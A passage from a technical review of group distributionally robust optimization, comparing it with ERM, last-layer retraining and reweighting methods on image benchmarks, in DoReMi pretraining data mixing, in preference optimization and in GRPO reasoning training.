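| Tissue slides, two small groups | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 |
| Tissue slides, one small group | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 |
| Ovarian follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 |

Neither method was tested under ideal conditions. The researchers reused training images for last-layer retraining, because setting some aside would have left even fewer for training the original network. In most cases the balanced set had only 32 images and the network already classified all of them correctly, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. The follicle dataset was the exception, with 93 images per group and an initial accuracy of 81.6% on the balanced set. Last-layer retraining worked well there, but its lead over group DRO may amount to only one or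 two of the roughly 150 test images.

Group DRO had to correct networks that had mostly memorized their data. This often took several hundred epochs, while last-layer retraining took only a few. The results are therefore better evidence about repairing an existing network than about training a new one.

Two more elaborate methods did better than both. RR-ClArC uses the group labels to find a direction in the network's features that represents the spurious attribute, then penalizes the network for being sensitive to that direction. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 60.5%. Counterfactual knowledge distillation alters each image slightly until the network's prediction changes. A teacher judges whether the class has actually changed, and if it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. This method averaged 63.4%, but it had help that the other methods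 lacked, because its teacher was a model trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. The ranking of all these methods is also uncertain, because most versions had only two validation images per small group.

### Better pretrained networks

The starting weights of a network can matter as much as the training method. Yang and colleagues tested this with ERM, JTT and last-layer retraining, but not group DRO. They fine-tuned vision transformers, a newer type of image network than ResNet50, pretrained on labelled image collections of different sizes. The largest collection, SWAG, contains 3.6 billion Instagram pictures labelled by hashtag.

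| Pretraining data | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, last-layer retraining | CheXpert, ERM | CheXpert, last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, 1.2 million images | 51.2 | 80.4 | 40.4 | 70.1 |
| ImageNet-21K, 14 million images | 69.9 | 87.2 | 47.5 | 69.1 |
| SWAG, 3.6 billion images | 82.7 | 87.5 | 48.7 | 72.5 |

On Waterbirds, better pretraining reduced the advantage of last-layer retraining from 29 points to 5. On chest X-rays, the advantage was still 24 points with the largest pretraining dataset, perhaps because its Instagram pictures have little in common with X-rays. Methods that correct for small groups may therefore be most useful when the task's data differ greatly from the pretraining data.

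Worst-group accuracy depends on more than the size of the pretraining collection. CLIP pretraining teaches a model to match images with captions. Vision transformers pretrained this way on 2.3 billion image–caption pairs had a worst-group accuracy of only 39.6% on Waterbirds after fine-tuning with ERM. Last-layer retraining raised this to 75.5%, so the information about the birds was largely present in the models' features, but ERM did not use it well.

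### Why scores differ between papers

The reported gap between ERM and group DRO can be very small in one paper and large in another. The table shows the worst-group accuracy of both methods, with group DRO's lead in brackets. The figures from Yang and colleagues are their results with attribute labels.

| Dataset | Sagawa and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
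| Waterbirds | 63.7 and 91.4 (27.7) | 85.5 and 87.1 (1.6) | 69.1 and 78.6 (9.5) |
| CelebA | 47.8 and 88.9 (41.1) | 79.7 and 86.9 (7.2) | 62.6 and 89.0 (26.4) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 and 77.7 (11.3) | 67.6 and 78.0 (10.4) | 66.8 and 76.0 (9.2) |

Group DRO's lead over ERM on MultiNLI is about the same in all three papers. On CelebA, the lead varies because ERM's scores span 32 points. Group DRO's CelebA scores are within about two points of each other, which is less than the sampling error for so few blond men.

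Much of that range probably comes from the search over settings. The best ERM model that Idrissi and colleagues found on CelebA used an $\ell_2$ penalty of 0.1, the same strong penalty with which Sagawa and colleagues' ERM model had scored 37.8%. But its learning rate was ten times as high, so the penalty shrank the weights ten times as fast. On Waterbirds, their best ERM model used batches of only four images, while Sagawa and colleagues used 128.

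ERM also needs a more extensive search over settings to find a good model. On Waterbirds, its five best combinations of settings ranged from 79.4% to 85.6%, compared with 86.4% to 88.2% for group DRO. A smaller search would probably have lowered ERM's score more than group DRO's, making group DRO look better. Group DRO's smaller need for tuning helps someone with little time for it, but this is different from scoring higher after thorough tuning.

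On Waterbirds, group DRO's score differs by almost 13 points between two papers. Sagawa and colleagues got the higher score by combining a strong $\ell_2$ penalty with offsets. Yang and colleagues tuned the learning rate, batch size and step size of the group weights, but not the $\ell_2$ penalty for image networks. They got 78.6%, close to the 76.9% that Sagawa and colleagues got with standard regularization. Early stopping could have made up for the missing penalty, but the stopping point that worked for Sagawa and colleagues came after only 38 training steps, which is easy to miss. On CelebA, one epoch takes over 1,200 steps, and early stopping alone was enough for a high score in both papers.

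Copying a baseline's score from another paper can therefore create or hide a lead of 20 points. A comparison is more informative if all methods use the same starting weights, group labels, validation data and tuning budget. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* came close to this in 2026 by using a single training recipe for Waterbirds, and the usual group DRO algorithm beat ERM by about five points.

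## Group reweighting in the training of language models

Large language models seldom bring their training loss close to zero, so lowering the loss on one group can still raise it on another. Group weights therefore continue to have an effect, which fades in a network that fits every example. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 105 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and its average loss per token on new text was still 1.64. This corresponds to giving the right next token a typical probability of about 19%. No model could reach zero, because most sentences can continue in more than one way.

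The groups also differ, since they may be sources of text, populations of annotators or levels of difficulty, and there is often no spurious correlation to remove. The weights mostly determine how much the model learns from each group, and training on one group can improve or worsen performance on the others.

### Choosing the mixture of pretraining data

Pretraining text comes from sources such as web pages, scientific papers and code, and developers have to decide how much of each to use. DoReMi makes this decision with group DRO in three steps:

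1. Train a small reference model, with 280 million parameters, on the default mixture.
2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, using group DRO with the sources as groups. Record the average of the group weights over all steps.
3. Draw the data for the large model in proportion to these averages, and train it in the ordinary way.

The weight update in step 2 uses each source's excess loss, the average over its tokens of

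$$\max\{\ell_{\text{proxy}} - \ell_{\text{ref}},\ 0\}.$$

The reference loss serves the same purpose as the baseline that Oren and colleagues subtracted from each topic's loss.

Xie and colleagues tested this on the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. DoReMi raised the share of general web pages from 11% to 61% and cut scientific papers from arXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%. The table lists the loss per token on new text.

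| Model and training | Worst source | Average of sources | Sources better than with the default mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, default mixture | 1.71 | 1.64 | |
| 8 billion, DoReMi mixture from a 280-million proxy | 1.46 | 1.40 | 22 of 22 |
| 1 billion, default mixture | 1.94 | 1.87 | |
| 1 billion, DoReMi mixture from a 1-billion proxy | 1.92 | 1.83 | 19 of 22 |
| The 1-billion proxy itself, trained with group DRO | 2.11 | 2.02 | 0 of 22 |

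The 8-billion model's average accuracy on five language tasks rose by 6.5 points. It matched the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000, and the two small models added only 8% to the training compute. Both the worst source and the average improved, but the gap between them hardly changed (0.07 before and 0.06 after). The new mixture seems better for every source but gives the worst one little extra protection. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples, and that extra training on the rest also improves the model on other sources.

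In the last row of the table, the 1-billion-parameter proxy trained with group DRO did worse than ordinary training on every source, although the weights it produced were useful. Xie and colleagues suspect this is because group DRO reweights the loss instead of resampling the data. A simple calculation supports this. The proxy draws equally from all 22 sources, so a batch of 512 has about 23 examples of general web text. At DoReMi's final weights for the smaller proxy, those 23 examples would carry 61% of the weight, which would make the updates noisy.

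The baselines for DoReMi included fixed weights. On the Pile, these were the weights of the default mixture. On a second dataset, GLaM, they were equal weights and weights that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks. One round of DoReMi did about as well on GLaM as equal weights. A second round, which used a reference model trained on the first round's mixture, did about as well as the tuned weights.

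### Attempts to reproduce or beat DoReMi

Equal weights have been hard to beat consistently. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of sources. DoReMi beat equal weights on three of them, by 0.2 to 0.4 points of perplexity, and lost on the other three, by 0.7, 5.3 and 6.9 points. It also needed two extra training runs. However, the comparison measured average perplexity, so it did not test DoReMi's own objective, which is to minimize the worst excess loss.

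Chen and colleagues trace the failures to how these methods estimate each source's effect. DoReMi's update amounts to assuming that training on a source lowers the loss only on that source. Their method, Aioli, measures during training how each source affects all the others. It beat equal weights on all six combinations, by an average of 0.27 points.

Newer tests are kinder to DoReMi, but the gains are modest:

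- Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DataFlex*, reimplemented it for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. It improved perplexity and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with the default proportions. The accuracy gains were under one point, at scores near the 25% expected from guessing.
- *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average accuracy over nine tasks of 35.4% with equal weights, 36.5% with DoReMi and 37.9% with its own method.
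- *CausalMix* (2026) applies DoReMi to fine-tuning data. With 100,000 examples, the average score over six tests was 27.0 with equal weights, 29.7 with DoReMi and 29.9 with the paper's best method. Two-thirds of DoReMi's gain came from a single test.

Some of DoReMi's successors reduce computation or improve results in special cases more than they improve general quality. *TANDEM* (2026) reports similar performance to earlier methods when data are plentiful and a clear advantage only when data are scarce. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that DoReMi's search takes over 87 times as much computation as its own method, and that DoReMi's weights oscillated.

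### Preferences that conflict

After pretraining, developers often train a model on pairs of answers in which a person preferred one to the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this with the loss

$$-\log \sigma(\beta h), \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives its probabilities before this training. The prompt is $x$, the preferred answer is $y_w$, and the rejected answer is $y_l$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the model shifts probability towards the preferred answer.

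When two populations prefer opposite answers to the same prompt, no model that treats them alike can satisfy both. If 80% of annotators prefer answer A and 20% prefer B, the average loss is lowest at $\beta h = \log 4$ in favor of A, where the loss is 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority. The worst-group loss is lowest at $h = 0$, where both groups have a loss of 0.69 and the model has learned nothing from either. Fixed equal weights give the same result.

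Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, reduce this conflict by adding the annotator's group to the prompt, so that the model can answer each group differently. Group robust preference optimization applies the exponential weight update to the groups' preference losses. It draws examples at their natural frequency and multiplies both the loss in the weight update and the gradient by $N/N_g$, the inverse of the group's share of the data. The convergence guarantee requires convex losses, a condition that holds when only the last layer of the language model is trained.

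The only comparison of the robust method with fixed weights used synthetic data, with two groups and 300 preference pairs. When the groups differed mainly in size, weights inversely proportional to group size performed almost as well as the robust method. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, these weights had no effect, and the robust method had a lower worst-group loss.

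Ramesh and colleagues tested the robust method on a real language model, Gemma-2B, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They treated each country's most popular answer as preferred and a random alternative as rejected. Averaged over five runs, the method improved both loss and accuracy for the country with the worst results and narrowed the differences between countries. The only baseline was the same preference training without group weights.

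Weighting groups by inverse size might have done poorly here. The second and fifth groups did worst. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Both have more examples than the average country, so inverse-size weights would have reduced their influence.

Choosing one preferred answer per country also hides disagreement within the country. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) finds that ordinary DPO favors majority preferences when annotators disagree. A worst-country objective can't correct this if the minority's answers are never marked as preferred.

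*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026), a successor, also allows for changes in each group's prompts and preferences. It limits how far the group weights can move from their training proportions. If the limit is 0.1, a group with 2% of the data can get at most 12% of the weight, so the method may protect small groups less than group DRO does. Jian and Yang report results better than or competitive with those of DPO and its robust variants. Their error bound for a simplified model shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as many examples from that group.

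### Difficulty levels in reinforcement learning

The abbreviation GRPO stands both for group robust preference optimization and for an unrelated method, group relative policy optimization, which trains models to solve problems with checkable answers. In the second method, a "group" is a set of answers that the model samples for one prompt. Each answer earns a reward $r$, such as 1 if right and −1 if wrong, and training makes the answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

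$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean of the rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}.$$

If one of four answers is right, it has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward-based update.

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, add group DRO to this method. They sort prompts into ten bins by pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight sampled answers is right. They estimate it from the model's recent attempts, so the bins change as training proceeds, unlike the fixed groups of ordinary group DRO. They tested two ways of using the bins, separately:

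- **Prompt-GDRO** multiplies the advantages of prompts in a bin by a weight that grows exponentially with a moving average of the bin's loss. Old losses lose half their influence in about five updates, whereas in the original algorithm they count forever.
- **Rollout-GDRO** varies the number of answers per prompt between 2 and 12 while keeping the average at 4. The supporting theory says that the number should be proportional to the standard deviation of a bin's gradients. If two equally common bins have standard deviations in the ratio 3 to 1, they should get 6 and 2 answers, which cuts the variance of the combined gradient by 20%.

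The experiments used Qwen3-Base models of three sizes, trained on about 14,100 mathematics problems. The baseline was group relative policy optimization with uniform sampling and four answers per prompt. The table gives pass@8 in percent, with gains over the baseline in percentage points and then in relative terms.

| Parameters | Baseline | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.74 | 55.68 (4.94 points, 9.74%) | 56.14 (5.40 points, 10.64%) |
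| 4 billion | 56.31 | 63.70 (7.39 points, 13.13%) | 62.27 (5.96 points, 10.59%) |
| 8 billion | 62.04 | 67.60 (5.56 points, 8.96%) | 67.75 (5.71 points, 9.20%) |

The reported gains of up to 13.13% and 10.64% are relative, and amount to 7.4 and 5.4 percentage points. They are gains in average performance on benchmarks, taken from the best checkpoint of each run. The only worst-group result is from a small study of Prompt-GDRO on the MATH dataset, where accuracy on the worst group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%.

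Neither method really trains for the worst bin. Rollout-GDRO's theoretical objective is to minimize total noise, and Prompt-GDRO initially gave more weight to bins with higher success rates than the typical prompt. Avoiding the hardest prompts makes sense because if a prompt's pass@8 is below 10%, four sampled answers will all be wrong about 95% of the time or more, leaving almost no gradient for extra weight to scale up. In supervised training, by contrast, a misclassified waterbird gives a large gradient every time.

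Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Task GRPO* that the loss is also a poor measure of difficulty. Advantages cancel out within a prompt, so the objective can be zero both when the model fails completely and when it always succeeds. The same problem seems to affect Prompt-GDRO, which updates its weights from that kind of loss.

Ramesh and colleagues use whole tasks, including number puzzles, logic puzzles and pattern-finding problems, as groups and base the weights on the rewards instead. Weighting strictly by the worst task still failed, because nearly all the weight went to one task at a time and jumped to another when that task became the worst. They therefore also raise the weights of tasks that are improving slowly.

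The method also corrects the sampling. Suppose two tasks have equal weights, but 80% of the prompts in the first and 20% in the second produce no gradient. The first task then supplies only a fifth of the useful prompts. The sampler keeps drawing prompts, within a fixed budget, until the useful ones match the intended proportions.

This work did raise accuracy on the worst task, by 16 to 28 points over group relative policy optimization and by 6 points over DAPO, a variant that discards prompts that produce no gradient. Both baselines gave the tasks fixed equal weights. With nine tasks, emphasizing the worst one more raised its accuracy but lowered average accuracy.

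Fixed unequal weights would be a stronger baseline. *Chem-R* (2025), which trains a chemistry model, measures each task's validation accuracy once, before reinforcement learning starts, and then samples the tasks with lower accuracy more often. Neither Panaganti and colleagues nor Ramesh and colleagues list such weights among their main baselines, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from updating the weights during training and how much from starting with better ones.
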